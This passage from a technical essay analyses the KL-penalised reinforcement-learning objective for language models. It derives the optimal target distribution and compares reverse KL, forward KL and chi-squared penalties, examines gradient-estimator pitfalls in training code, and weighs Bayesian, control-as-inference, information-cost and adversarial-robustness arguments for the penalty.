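The single-run objective also fits the axioms better, because it is an expected utility. The average-visits objective violates the independence axiom. Always going left and always going right both score 0, but a coin toss between them scores 0.693. As with the limit on average fuel use, the value of a run depends on what might have happened in other runs.

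That dependence is reasonable when someone will use many runs together. An engineer who gathers training data from thousands of runs needs the pooled data to cover the building, but it doesn't matter if each run covers only one room. A company may want a language model to give different users different answers, which is a property of the whole set of responses.

Imitation may require a third kind of objective, one that compares distributions over whole runs. Suppose a courier works in the north of a town on half of all days and in the south on the others, and each day is one run. If every run had to match the courier's average visits, the courier's own behaviour would fail, because each run covers only one part of town. Matching only the average over runs would allow the courier's behaviour, but it would also allow a learner to cross town at noon every day, which the courier never does.

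## What a divergence penalty optimises

The objective for training a language model with a KL penalty is nonlinear in the policy's distribution, like the entropy of state visits. Write p(y) for the policy's probability of giving response y, ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, and R(y) for the reward. The objective is

J(p) = E_p[R] − β KL(p||ref)

where E_p is the average over responses drawn from p. Few nonlinear objectives have a solution that fits on one line, but this one does, so we can say exactly what perfect training would produce.

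### The target distribution

KL(p||ref) is the average of log(p/ref) under p, so J(p) is the average of R − β log(p/ref). This net reward is the reward minus a charge on responses that have become more likely than under the reference, plus a rebate on those that have become less likely. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would increase J. At the optimum it must therefore equal the same constant c for every response:

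R(y) − β log(p(y)/ref(y)) = c

Solving for p gives the target distribution

p*(y) = ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(R/β)].

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.5 for the prompt with five possible answers, three of them correct. A reward of 1 multiplies a correct answer's weight by exp(2), or 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves a wrong answer's weight unchanged. After rescaling, the reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.176, 0.388, 0.317, 0.060 and 0.060, so the policy is correct 88% of the time, up from 50%. Every answer has the same net reward of 0.717, because the divergence term subtracts 0.283 from a correct answer's reward of 1 and adds 0.717 to a wrong answer's reward of 0.

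Dymetman also states an identity that scores every other policy. The definition of p* implies R = β log(p*/ref) + β log Z, and substituting this into J leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p||p*).

Only the last term depends on p, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target. For example, the filtered model has a reverse KL of 0.127 to the target, so its penalised reward is 0.063 below the maximum of 0.717. The identity still holds when a model cannot represent the target. Training then favours the representable policy with the smallest reverse KL, which may give far fewer different responses than the target.

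*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Z cancels when one compares two responses:

log[p*(y₁)/p*(y₂)] = log[ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw several consequences from this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds are the same as under the reference policy, whatever β is. If the rewards differ, a small β magnifies the effect of that difference on the odds. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

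A better response that is rare under the reference is more likely in the target than a worse but more common one only when β is small enough. In one example, the better response has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95 under the reference, while the more common one has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05. The two are equally likely in the target when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the better response is more likely when β is lower.

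### The value of the optimum

The best achievable score, β log E_ref[exp(R/β)], is the exponential utility of the reward that the reference policy earns, with λ = 1/β. In the example, the reference earns 0 or 1 with equal chance, and its exponential utility with λ = 2 is 0.717. Because λ is positive, this utility is risk-seeking and values the gamble above its mean of 0.5. The score can exceed the mean because the trained policy can shift probability towards the good outcomes, although doing so incurs a divergence penalty.

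*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes both attitudes to risk in this way. A cautious agent's exponential utility is the expected reward after an imaginary opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes, plus a KL penalty for the shift. With λ = −1, for instance, the even chance of 0 or 2 was worth 0.57. The opponent raises the probability of 0 to 0.88, which reduces the mean to 0.238, and the penalty of 0.328 brings the total to 0.57.

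When β is large, the optimal value exceeds the mean reward under the reference by about the reward variance divided by 2β. This follows from an expansion in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022). If the reference always or never answers a prompt correctly, the reward on that prompt has no variance, so the optimum is the reference itself.

### Decisions with several steps

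If the agent pays the penalty at every step, the same calculation works backwards from the end. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally, with future penalties included, and V(s) for the value of the state. The soft Bellman equations are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(next state)]

V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(Q(s,a)/β)]

and the optimal policy is p*(a|s) = ref(a|s) exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β). *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states them for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Ordinary dynamic programming takes the largest Q in each state, and the second equation replaces this maximum with a smooth version of it.

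If the reference policy in the bus engine example keeps or replaces the engine with equal probability in both states, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 keeps a low-mileage engine 90% of the time but replaces a high-mileage one only 53% of the time. The choice at high mileage has little effect on the return, too little to justify a large penalty. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one 90% of the time. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the one that is optimal without a penalty.

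The first equation takes an ordinary average over the next state, and only the second contains exponentials. The manager is therefore optimistic about future decisions, which a policy can control, but neutral about the risk that the engine ages.

In text generation, the only randomness comes from the policy's own choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value of an unfinished response in this case as β log E_ref[exp(R/β)], where the expectation is over the reference policy's possible completions. Suppose answers 1 and 4 begin with one token and answers 2, 3 and 5 with another. With β at 0.5, the values after these tokens are 0.519 and 0.798. The probability of the token that begins answers 1 and 4 falls from 0.35 under the reference to 0.236, and the policy then gives answer 1 with probability 0.747. The overall probability of answer 1 is therefore 0.176, the same as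 when the whole response was a single action.

This agreement depends on using the soft values. Many algorithms instead use the average reward that the current policy would earn after each token, which here is 0.286 or 0.615. Zhang shows in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) that the token-level targets then generally multiply to a different distribution over responses. In the example, answers 1 and 2 are both correct, but answer 2 becomes 2.44 times as likely as answer 1 instead of 2.2 times.

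### Entropy bonuses

The KL divergence from a policy to the uniform distribution over n responses is log n minus the policy's entropy. Adding a bonus of η times the entropy is therefore equivalent to subtracting a KL penalty of strength η with a uniform reference. The target is then proportional to exp(R/η), so responses with the same reward are equally likely. The coin-tossing reference for the bus engine was an example of a uniform reference.

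A uniform reference is reasonable for two actions but not for text, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose one string in 10⁴⁰ is a correct answer. For the target to be correct half the time, exp(1/η) must be 10⁴⁰, so η must be about 0.011. Longer answers would need an even smaller η. Using a language model as the reference avoids this problem because the model already puts most of its probability on sensible text.

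An objective can contain both terms. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum with a KL penalty of β and an entropy bonus of η, which is proportional to

ref^(β/(β+η)) × exp(R/(β+η)).

The exponent on the reference is below 1, so the bonus moves the reference's probability ratios between answers closer to 1. With β and η both 0.25, the five-answer policy is correct 90% of the time, and answer 2 is 1.48 times as likely as answer 1, whereas a KL penalty alone always leaves that ratio at 2.2.

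### Forward KL and chi-squared penalties

Other divergences have similar optima. Let w be the ratio p/ref, and let the penalty be β times the average of f(w) under the reference. At the optimum, R − β f′(w) is the same for every response with nonzero probability. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the general solution. In the table, λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

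| Penalty | f(w) | Optimal policy | Correct at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | w log w | ref × exp((R − λ)/β) | 88% |
| Forward KL | −log w | ref × β/(λ − R) | 81% |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | ref × max(0, 1 + (R − λ)/(2β)) | 75% |

For forward KL in the five-answer example, λ is 1.309, so the penalty multiplies each correct answer's probability by 1.62 and each wrong answer's by 0.38. For chi-squared, λ is 0.5 and the factors are 1.5 and 0.5. Each factor depends only on the reward, so all three penalties preserve the reference's relative odds among the correct answers. Switching between these penalties would not make the mix of correct answers more even here, even with perfect training.

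The penalties differ in how they treat wrong answers as β falls:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 80.9% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 89.0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% | 100% |

Chi-squared starts lowest but reaches the filtered model at β = 0.25 and stays there. This happens because the slope of f is finite as the ratio w approaches zero, so a bad enough response gets probability zero. Under reverse KL the slope is infinite, and the penalty for removing the last of a response's probability would outweigh any finite difference in reward. Belousov and Peters (2017), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, calculate when chi-squared starts to give responses zero probability. In the notation used here, it is when 2β equals the gap between the reference's average reward and the worst reward, which is 0.5 in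 the example.

Belousov and Peters include a factor of ½ in the chi-squared divergence, as does *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), so values of β for chi-squared are easy to misread. With that factor, the threshold in this example would be 0.5.

Forward KL is infinite if the policy drops anything that the reference produces, so it also keeps every wrong answer, and more strongly than reverse KL does. However, it does not directly penalise responses that the reference never gives. Suppose a sixth answer has a reward of 2 and a reference probability of zero. With β at 0.5, the formulas in GX-Chen and colleagues give it a probability of 0.625, while the reverse KL penalty excludes it. This difference is mostly theoretical for language models, which normally give every string some probability.

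The forward KL penalty also lacks the identity that makes reverse KL convenient. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, maximising reward with a forward KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Intuitions about forward KL as a measure of fit may therefore not apply when it is used as a penalty.

### The filtered model as a limit

Under reverse KL, the target gives wrong answers some probability at every positive β and approaches the filtered model only as β goes to zero. Dymetman shows that this convergence depends on the direction of the divergence. The KL divergence from the filtered model to the target falls from 0.127 at β = 0.5 to 0.018 at β = 0.25, and continues towards zero. The divergence from the target to the filtered model is infinite at every positive β, because the target still gives some probability to answers that the filtered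 model excludes.

When β is exactly zero, all always-correct policies tie. At any positive β, however small, the filtered model scores highest among them because it is closest to the reference, but its advantage shrinks with β. Its advantage over a policy that always gives answer 1 is 1.61β, which is 0.0016 when β is 0.001. The objective still has a unique optimum, but noise in training could easily hide so small a difference.

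### What a value of β means

For a verifiable reward, the target's log-odds of success are the reference's log-odds plus 1/β. A penalty strength of β = 0.5 therefore adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises a reference success rate of 50% to 88%, 10% to 45%, and 1% to 7%.

Dymetman turns this around to find the β that corresponds to a chosen success rate m. If the reference succeeds with probability a, then

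1/β = log[m/(1 − m)] + log[(1 − a)/a].

For a target success rate of 90%, β must be 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, β must be infinite, since the reference itself is the target. The same β therefore sets different target success rates for different base models, and for different prompts in one experiment.

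Dymetman argues for specifying the success rate instead, and suggests estimating *a* by running the checker on a batch of the reference's responses. That works for an average over prompts, but a single hard prompt may take hundreds of samples before the reference succeeds once.

The choice of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β that suits a reward between 0 and 1 may not suit one between −10 and 10.

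At the small values of β common in practice, the penalty hardly lowers the target's success rate. A β of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the log-odds of success, so the target succeeds almost every time on any prompt that the reference answers correctly even once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If a model trained with this penalty still fails on such a prompt, either it can't represent the target or training hasn't found it.

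### Limits on each update

Many algorithms penalise distance from the policy at the previous update, rather than from a fixed reference, to prevent a single noisy batch of data from changing the policy too much. Belousov and Peters study penalties of this kind. Zhang uses one in which the reference is the copy of the model that generated the data. This copy is often a few updates old.

The two uses of a divergence have different results. An exact update with a KL penalty multiplies the previous policy by exp(R/β) and rescales. After k updates the policy is proportional to

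ref(y) exp(kR(y)/β),

which is the target of a permanent penalty with strength β/k. In the five-answer example with β at 0.5, the success rate is 88% after one update, 98.2% after two and 99.8% after three. With a permanent penalty of the same strength, the optimum stays at 88% however long training continues.

A limit on each update therefore changes the path of training but not the expected reward it approaches. Exact updates would lead to the filtered model because they preserve the odds among correct answers. Approximate updates may not preserve those odds, so they can lead to another policy with the same expected reward.

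Some algorithms discourage divergence from two policies at once. One is GRPO, which is widely used for language models and scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) presents a GRPO objective in which one part removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value under the policy that generated the data. Another part subtracts a permanent KL penalty for distance from a reference policy. Deleting the KL penalty leaves the first part in place.

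In intermediate cases, engineers sometimes reset the reference to the current policy during training, and each reset lets the exponential factor apply again. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the anchor. An anchor that keeps following the policy can slow the policy's drift but cannot keep it near its starting point. Readers can therefore infer little about the optimum from the phrase "trained with a KL penalty" unless they also know which policy is the reference and whether it moves.

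### When the code applies a different penalty

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because there are too many possible responses. Training code estimates it from sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas:

K1 = log(p/ref)

K3 = ref/p − 1 − log(ref/p)

K1 and K3 both equal the reverse KL on average. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and the trained coin lands heads 60% of the time. The reverse KL is then 0.020. K1 is 0.182 after heads and −0.223 after tails, while K3 is 0.016 after heads and 0.027 after tails. K3 is much less noisy when the policies are close, which explains its popularity.

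Training needs the gradient of the divergence, however, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. A small change in the policy affects the average by changing both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. Code that includes the estimate in the loss and differentiates it directly captures only the first effect, while code that subtracts the estimate from the reward captures only the second.

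For K1, the first effect averages to zero. Raising the probability p of heads increases K1 after heads at a rate of 1/p and reduces it after tails at a rate of 1/(1 − p). Heads occur with probability p and tails with probability 1 − p, so the two changes cancel on average. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise and no penalty on average.

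Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL. In small experiments where they could compute the optimum, training converged to the forward KL solution. In the five-answer example, an engineer who meant to aim for 88% correct would be aiming for 81%. The 81% figure is calculated by treating each response as a single action. When the code applies K3 token by token, the gradient also leaves out how an early token affects the divergence of later ones, and the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

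Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the practical effects by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. In these runs, the current policy generated all the training data.

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
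| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Close to a token-level forward KL | Stable, with lower scores |

At β = 0.05, Qwen scored a relative 6.21% higher on mathematics tests with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19.06% higher on science questions outside the training domain. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). The correct gradient gave better results in all four comparisons, but the experiments don't show that it mainly helps with unfamiliar tasks.

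The strength of the penalty may also explain part of the gap. The same β implies a lower success rate under forward KL than under reverse KL, and both stable configurations scored worse as β increased. A smaller β might therefore have narrowed the gap for K3. Shah and colleagues measured the models' entropy and forward KL during training but could not explain the difference from those measurements.

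They also ran training asynchronously, using data generated by copies of the model that were several updates old. None of the four configurations has the correct gradient in this setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable. On a code-reasoning task with fresh data, however, training without a penalty did best.

One correction is to include either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which captures both effects. In a shorter experiment by Shah and colleagues, this did better than K3 in the loss alone. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version in the verl software library that reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, which is correct for a single action when the data come from the current policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the ratio of a token's probability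 under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. DeepSeek's researchers found that the uncorrected version could give huge weight to tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, which made training unstable. They add that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

*What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account from November 2026, reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still uses K3 in the loss. Many published results about "the KL penalty" therefore concern something closer to a token-level forward KL, and are weaker evidence about the reverse KL objective than they appear to be.

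## Arguments for a KL penalty as part of the goal

Suppose two responses, A and B, both earn a reward of 1, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With a reverse KL penalty of strength β = 0.5, a policy that always gives A scores 1 − 0.5 × log 2, or 0.653, and so does a policy that always gives B. A policy that gives each response half the time scores 1, because it matches the reference and incurs no penalty.

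This violates the independence axiom. A and B tie, so mixing each equally with B should produce another tie. But mixing A with B gives the coin toss, which scores 1, while mixing B with B gives B, which scores 0.653. No utilities for A and B can reproduce this ranking, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the midpoint of the two and cannot exceed both. The objective also violates the weaker condition that mixing two options with the same alternative must never reverse their order. If B's reward falls to 0.9, always giving A scores 0.653 and always giving B scores 0.553. Mixing each equally with A reverses the order, with scores of 0.653 and 0.95.

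Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that counting the penalty as part of each response's reward turns the penalised objective into an expected reward. But this net reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the reward for A rises from 0.653 to 1 when the policy starts tossing the coin, even though A is the same text.

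The breach concerns only the randomness that the policy supplies. The soft Bellman equations take an ordinary average over what the environment does, and their solution remains optimal at every later step. The staged trades that exploit the Allais choices therefore don't work here, but a different trade does. Suppose one response earns 1, another earns 0, and the reference gives each half the time. The best achievable score is 0.717. Deleting the bad response, so that the reference always gives the good one, raises the score to 1. An agent with this objective would therefore give up as much as 0.283 of reward to remove an option that it could decline.

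That looks foolish unless declining the option has a real downside. Defenders of the penalty have tried to explain what that downside might be, or why a sensible designer would act as if there were one.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues argue that training a language model on human preferences is a Bayesian update. They start from the premise that a language model should represent a whole distribution of good text rather than produce only the single best response, even if the reward were perfect. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(R/β) is the likelihood, and their rescaled product, the posterior, is the target distribution of the penalised objective. Training approximates this target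 by minimising a reverse KL divergence, which statisticians call variational inference. On this view the designer wants the posterior, and the penalty appears when the divergence is expanded.

Korbak and colleagues also argue from practical results that the divergence explains why the penalised objective works. Maximising reward alone has made text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising a reward do about as well as the penalised objective. Even if this explanation is right, it is a finding about which training methods work, and someone who cares only about reward could accept it.

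Treating the reward as evidence is the hardest step to justify, because a likelihood is the probability of some event and a reward doesn't always correspond to one. It does if R is the log-probability that a reader finds the text inoffensive. Then exp(R) is the probability of that event, and with β = 1 the target distribution is the reference distribution conditioned on it.

A verifiable reward can also be read this way. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the target unchanged, and at β = 0.5 it gives likelihoods of 1 for a correct answer and exp(−2), or 0.135, for a wrong one. The policy that is correct 88% of the time in the five-answer example is then the reference conditioned on acceptance by a checker that passes every correct answer and 13.5% of wrong ones. On this reading, the checker's error rate determines β, so a designer who picks β by preference misreports the evidence. If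 the checker makes no errors, Bayes' rule gives the filtered model, which is the limit as β goes to zero.

Small values of β are hard to interpret when people's judgements determine the reward. Setting β to 0.001 raises exp(R) to the power of 1,000, as if a thousand independent readers had given the same verdict. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers "limited guidance" in such cases. Their view also doesn't yet explain the observation that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

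A separate problem is that a language model's probabilities largely reflect how often people write things, while the prior should represent how likely a response is to be good before anyone looks at the reward. In the five-answer example, answer 2 stays 2.2 times as likely as answer 1 in the posterior, although both are correct.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a use for which the prior should contain the frequencies with which people write things. The developer of a text predictor may want the distribution of text that would appear under some condition, and can use the reward to specify that condition. This argument supports the penalty for predictors but not for coding assistants, whose developers have no interest in reproducing programmers' habits in their natural proportions.

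In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues argue that the usual objective lacks a theoretical justification when treated as a loss plus a regulariser. They start instead from an explicit model of how preference data carry information about a target language model. This approach supplies the missing event, but it assumes that such a target exists.

### Whether variety belongs in the reward

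In an online discussion of Korbak and colleagues' argument, several critics rejected its opening premise. One replied that the best action isn't random, so training should often converge to a policy with zero entropy. For a user who wants ten different attempts at a problem, this critic suggested rewarding each attempt for solving it given that the earlier ones failed, so that near-copies earn little reward. The critic saw staying close to web text as a shortcut, useful mainly for keeping the policy exploring and changing it slowly enough for the reward model to remain accurate. Another critic called the penalty an optimisation hack and said that anyone who values diversity should include diversity explicitly in the objective.

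Defenders answered that reward models are imperfect and may miss knowledge and values contained in human writing, so a good Bayesian wouldn't trust the reward blindly. One defender thought the disagreement was about whether a language model is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a user may want only the best translation or summary, but say a full distribution is still useful in those cases because it shows how uncertain the model is and lets users compare many candidates and choose one.

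The critics seem right that encouraging variety doesn't require a KL penalty. A reward for a set of ten responses is an ordinary utility function in which the set is the outcome. It satisfies the independence axiom and lets the designer choose which differences between responses count. A KL penalty only preserves the reference policy's existing mix of responses, even if that mix is uneven.

The reply about imperfect rewards is more persuasive, but it supports a different claim, that the penalty is a safeguard against a flawed proxy reward. A designer with an accurate reward would have no reason to keep the penalty.

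### Conditioning on success in a random environment

The Bayesian defence is part of a broader programme called control as inference, which *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out in full. Each step of a run has an added yes-or-no variable for "this step was optimal". A constant is subtracted from the rewards so that none is above zero, and the probability of "yes" is the exponential of the resulting reward. To find a policy, one assumes that every answer was "yes" and infers which actions the agent probably took. This multiplies each run's prior probability by the exponential of its return.

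If the policy is the only source of randomness, the result is the optimal policy for the penalised objective. Levine shows that the result differs from the optimal policy when the environment is also random. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. Each action has probability 0.5 under the reference policy, and β is 0.5.

| | Safe action | Gamble | Result |
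|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 0 | |
| Weight when conditioning whole runs on reward | e² = 7.4 | ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ = 27.3 | Gamble favoured 3.7 to 1 |
| Weight under the penalised objective | e² = 7.4 | e⁰ = 1 | Safe action favoured 7.4 to 1 |

The policy from conditioning earns 0.21 on average, less than the reference (0.5) and the penalised optimum (0.88).

The Bayesian update is correct. If someone reports that a run went very well, the agent probably did gamble, and the gamble almost certainly yielded 2 (updated probability 99.97%). But the agent can't choose how the gamble turns out, so the probable cause of a past success is a poor guide to what it should do next. Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can influence the environment, subject to a penalty. Conditioning replaces the ordinary average over the next state with a risk-seeking exponential utility, under which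 the gamble is worth 1.65.

Levine's correction is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and, among the distributions that a policy can produce, find the closest match to the distribution conditioned on success. This restores the soft Bellman equations. The method is still a form of variational inference, but it works because it adds the assumption that agents control only their actions, which doesn't follow from conditioning on success.

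The difference disappears when a model writes a single response, since nothing outside the model is random, but it returns when the model queries a search engine or negotiates with a customer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends Korbak and colleagues' equivalence to agents that act over many steps, and proves it for distributions over whole sequences of states. The proof optimizes over all such distributions, but in a random environment a policy can produce only some of them, and the best one overall may depend on lucky outcomes that the policy can't control.

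### Unknowns that last

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) instead criticizes control as inference for ignoring what the agent doesn't know. In their example, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 either always pays 2 or always pays −2, and the agent considers both equally likely. Every other action pays slightly less than 1. The payoffs are the same as in the gamble, but here trying action 2 once shows the agent what it will always pay.

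The best plan is to try action 2 once and then keep whichever action is better. Compared with knowing from the start whether action 2 is good, this plan loses nothing if it is good and 3 if it is bad, an average of 1.5. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the inference tradition, instead scores action 2 by its average payoff of 0. With 100 actions, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the agent would pick action 2 about once in 730 attempts. If action 2 is good, the agent loses about 1 on each attempt where it picks another action.

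O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend K-learning instead, which averages the exponential of each action's value over the agent's uncertainty about that value. For action 2 this is ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ again, so K-learning favors action 2 over action 1 by 3.7 to 1. The same calculation led to a bad choice in the gamble. Optimism helps when the unknown is fixed, because the agent can use what it learns on every later attempt. The gamble is a new coin toss each time, so the agent learns nothing from the result.

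In their experiments, K-learning lost at most 2.2 on this problem however many actions there were, while soft Q-learning's losses grew with the number of actions. They also tested a grid in which the agent finds the only positive reward by moving right at every step, and each of those moves gives a small negative reward. K-learning worked on large grids and soft Q-learning didn't, both with tables of values and with neural networks.

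Later work has tried to repair the framework. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the framework's posteriors invalid and proposes a full Bayesian treatment. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a second yes-or-no variable for the agent's uncertainty, so the agent explores more in areas it is uncertain about.

O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that the standard algorithms often perform very well when exploration isn't the bottleneck. Their criticism doesn't show that the penalised objective is the wrong goal, but it does weaken the claim that Bayes' rule justifies it. The quantity that control as inference treats as the probability that an action is optimal can be far from the probability a Bayesian agent would assign given its observations.

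### Deviation as a real cost

Another defence holds that departing from default behaviour uses up resources. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. Ordinary expected utility ignores the cost of finding the best action. They propose to subtract it, and they derive its form from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities:

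- It depends only on the probability of what remains.
- It adds up, so narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing all at once.
- It is larger when what remains is less probable.

If a first stage keeps a fraction p of the probability and a second keeps a fraction q of the rest, the cost of reaching pq must equal the cost of p plus the cost of q. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies this and also rises as p falls. Picking one of eight equally likely options, for instance, costs three times as much as picking one of two. Ortega and Braun compare this with compressing a gas at constant temperature, where squeezing a molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −log p. Averaged over an agent's choices, the cost of moving from the reference to a policy p is β KL(p||ref). Subtracting it from expected utility gives the penalised objective, with β as the price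 of information. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.)

In control engineering, a KL penalty can represent the effort of controlling a system. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* applies a scheme of Todorov's to a mobile robot. The scheme separates a system's passive dynamics, meaning how it moves when left alone, from the effect of control. If the passive motion has Gaussian noise and control only shifts its mean, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The penalty is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 2 for a shift of two. Engineers have long penalized squared effort for other reasons.

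Neuroscientists use the same idea to describe animals. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* models the brain as incurring a KL penalty when it departs from a default policy. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* measures the complexity of a mouse's path by its divergence from the path of a mouse that doesn't know where the platform is.

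This defence best explains the breach of independence. If a shop gives away a coin toss between A and B but charges 0.347 for A or B alone, a customer who likes A and B equally takes the free toss. Nobody would call this irrational, because the customer's preferences over A, B and money satisfy all the axioms, and the customer chooses the toss only because of the shop's prices. Paying to remove a bad option also makes sense if avoiding it takes effort.

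For a language model, it is hard to identify a resource whose use the KL penalty would measure. Once training is over, generating a token takes the same computation whether its probability is close to the reference's or far from it. A designer could count the resources used in training, but those are used only once, and there is no obvious reason for the amount to be proportional to the KL divergence.

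A penalty for search effort is more realistic for a system that searches when someone uses it, but the penalty may then have the wrong form. If a system draws complete responses from the reference until one has two independent properties, each found in one response in ten, it needs 100 draws on average. If it can secure the first property before working on the second, it needs about 10 attempts at each stage, or 20 in total. The effort therefore depends on how the system searches as well as on the probability of the target, contrary to the first assumption.

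Even where the assumptions hold, the penalty describes a limitation of the agent. Ortega and Braun recover ordinary expected utility as the resources needed to process information go to zero. A designer who could reduce those resources would do so, and would have no reason to add the penalty to a machine that didn't have the limitation.

### An opponent who alters the reward

A designer who doubts the reward might want a policy that does well even if the reward is somewhat wrong. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the KL penalty provides a guarantee of this kind. Imagine that an opponent sees the policy and then lowers the reward of each response y by an amount d(y), which is negative where the reward goes up. The opponent must satisfy

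E_ref[exp(d/β)] ≤ 1.

For any policy, the lowest expected reward the opponent can force equals the penalised score, and the worst change to the reward is d(y) = β log(p(y)/ref(y)). Maximising the penalised objective therefore means choosing the policy with the highest guaranteed expected reward.

When the policy is optimal, this change makes every response worth the same (0.717 in the five-answer example with β = 0.5), so no other policy would do better against this opponent. Game theorists call this indifference, and it is typical of two-player equilibria.

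The same game explains why the coin toss beats always giving A or always giving B. If the policy always gives A, the opponent can lower A's reward by up to 0.347 in exchange for a large increase in B's reward. The coin toss hedges against this, because the increase for B helps the policy at least as much as the cut to A hurts it.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a similar result for entropy bonuses. They also gave an example of robustness in a simulated task, where a robot had to push a puck to a goal. Trained without obstacles, a robot with an entropy bonus learned many routes, while one trained on reward alone always used the same route. When they added a barrier, the robot trained on reward alone almost always hit it, while the one with the entropy bonus often got around it. They found that such robustness requires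 a fairly large entropy bonus.

Their analysis oddly implies that the policy isn't robust to its own training reward. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to the use of entropy instead of a divergence. For the coin toss between A and B, an entropy bonus with weight 0.5 gives a score of 1.347. This exceeds the true reward of 1, so it is a valid guarantee only if the opponent has to raise rewards. A KL penalty with a uniform reference gives the same optimal policy but a score of 1. The opponent may then leave the reward unchanged, and a stronger penalty protects against more changes instead of fewer.

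The usefulness of this guarantee depends on whether real errors satisfy the opponent's constraint. The opponent can lower the reward for a single response y by at most β log(1/ref(y)). With β at 0.5, that limit is 6.9 for a response that the reference gives once in a million times, but only 0.347 for one that it gives half the time. The guarantee therefore covers large errors on rare text, which are plausible when a reward model has seen little of it, but not a reward that overrates a common fault, such as flattery, by a whole point. At the small penalties common in practice, the guarantee is nearly useless, since with β at 0.001 the limit for even the one-in-a-million response is 0.014.

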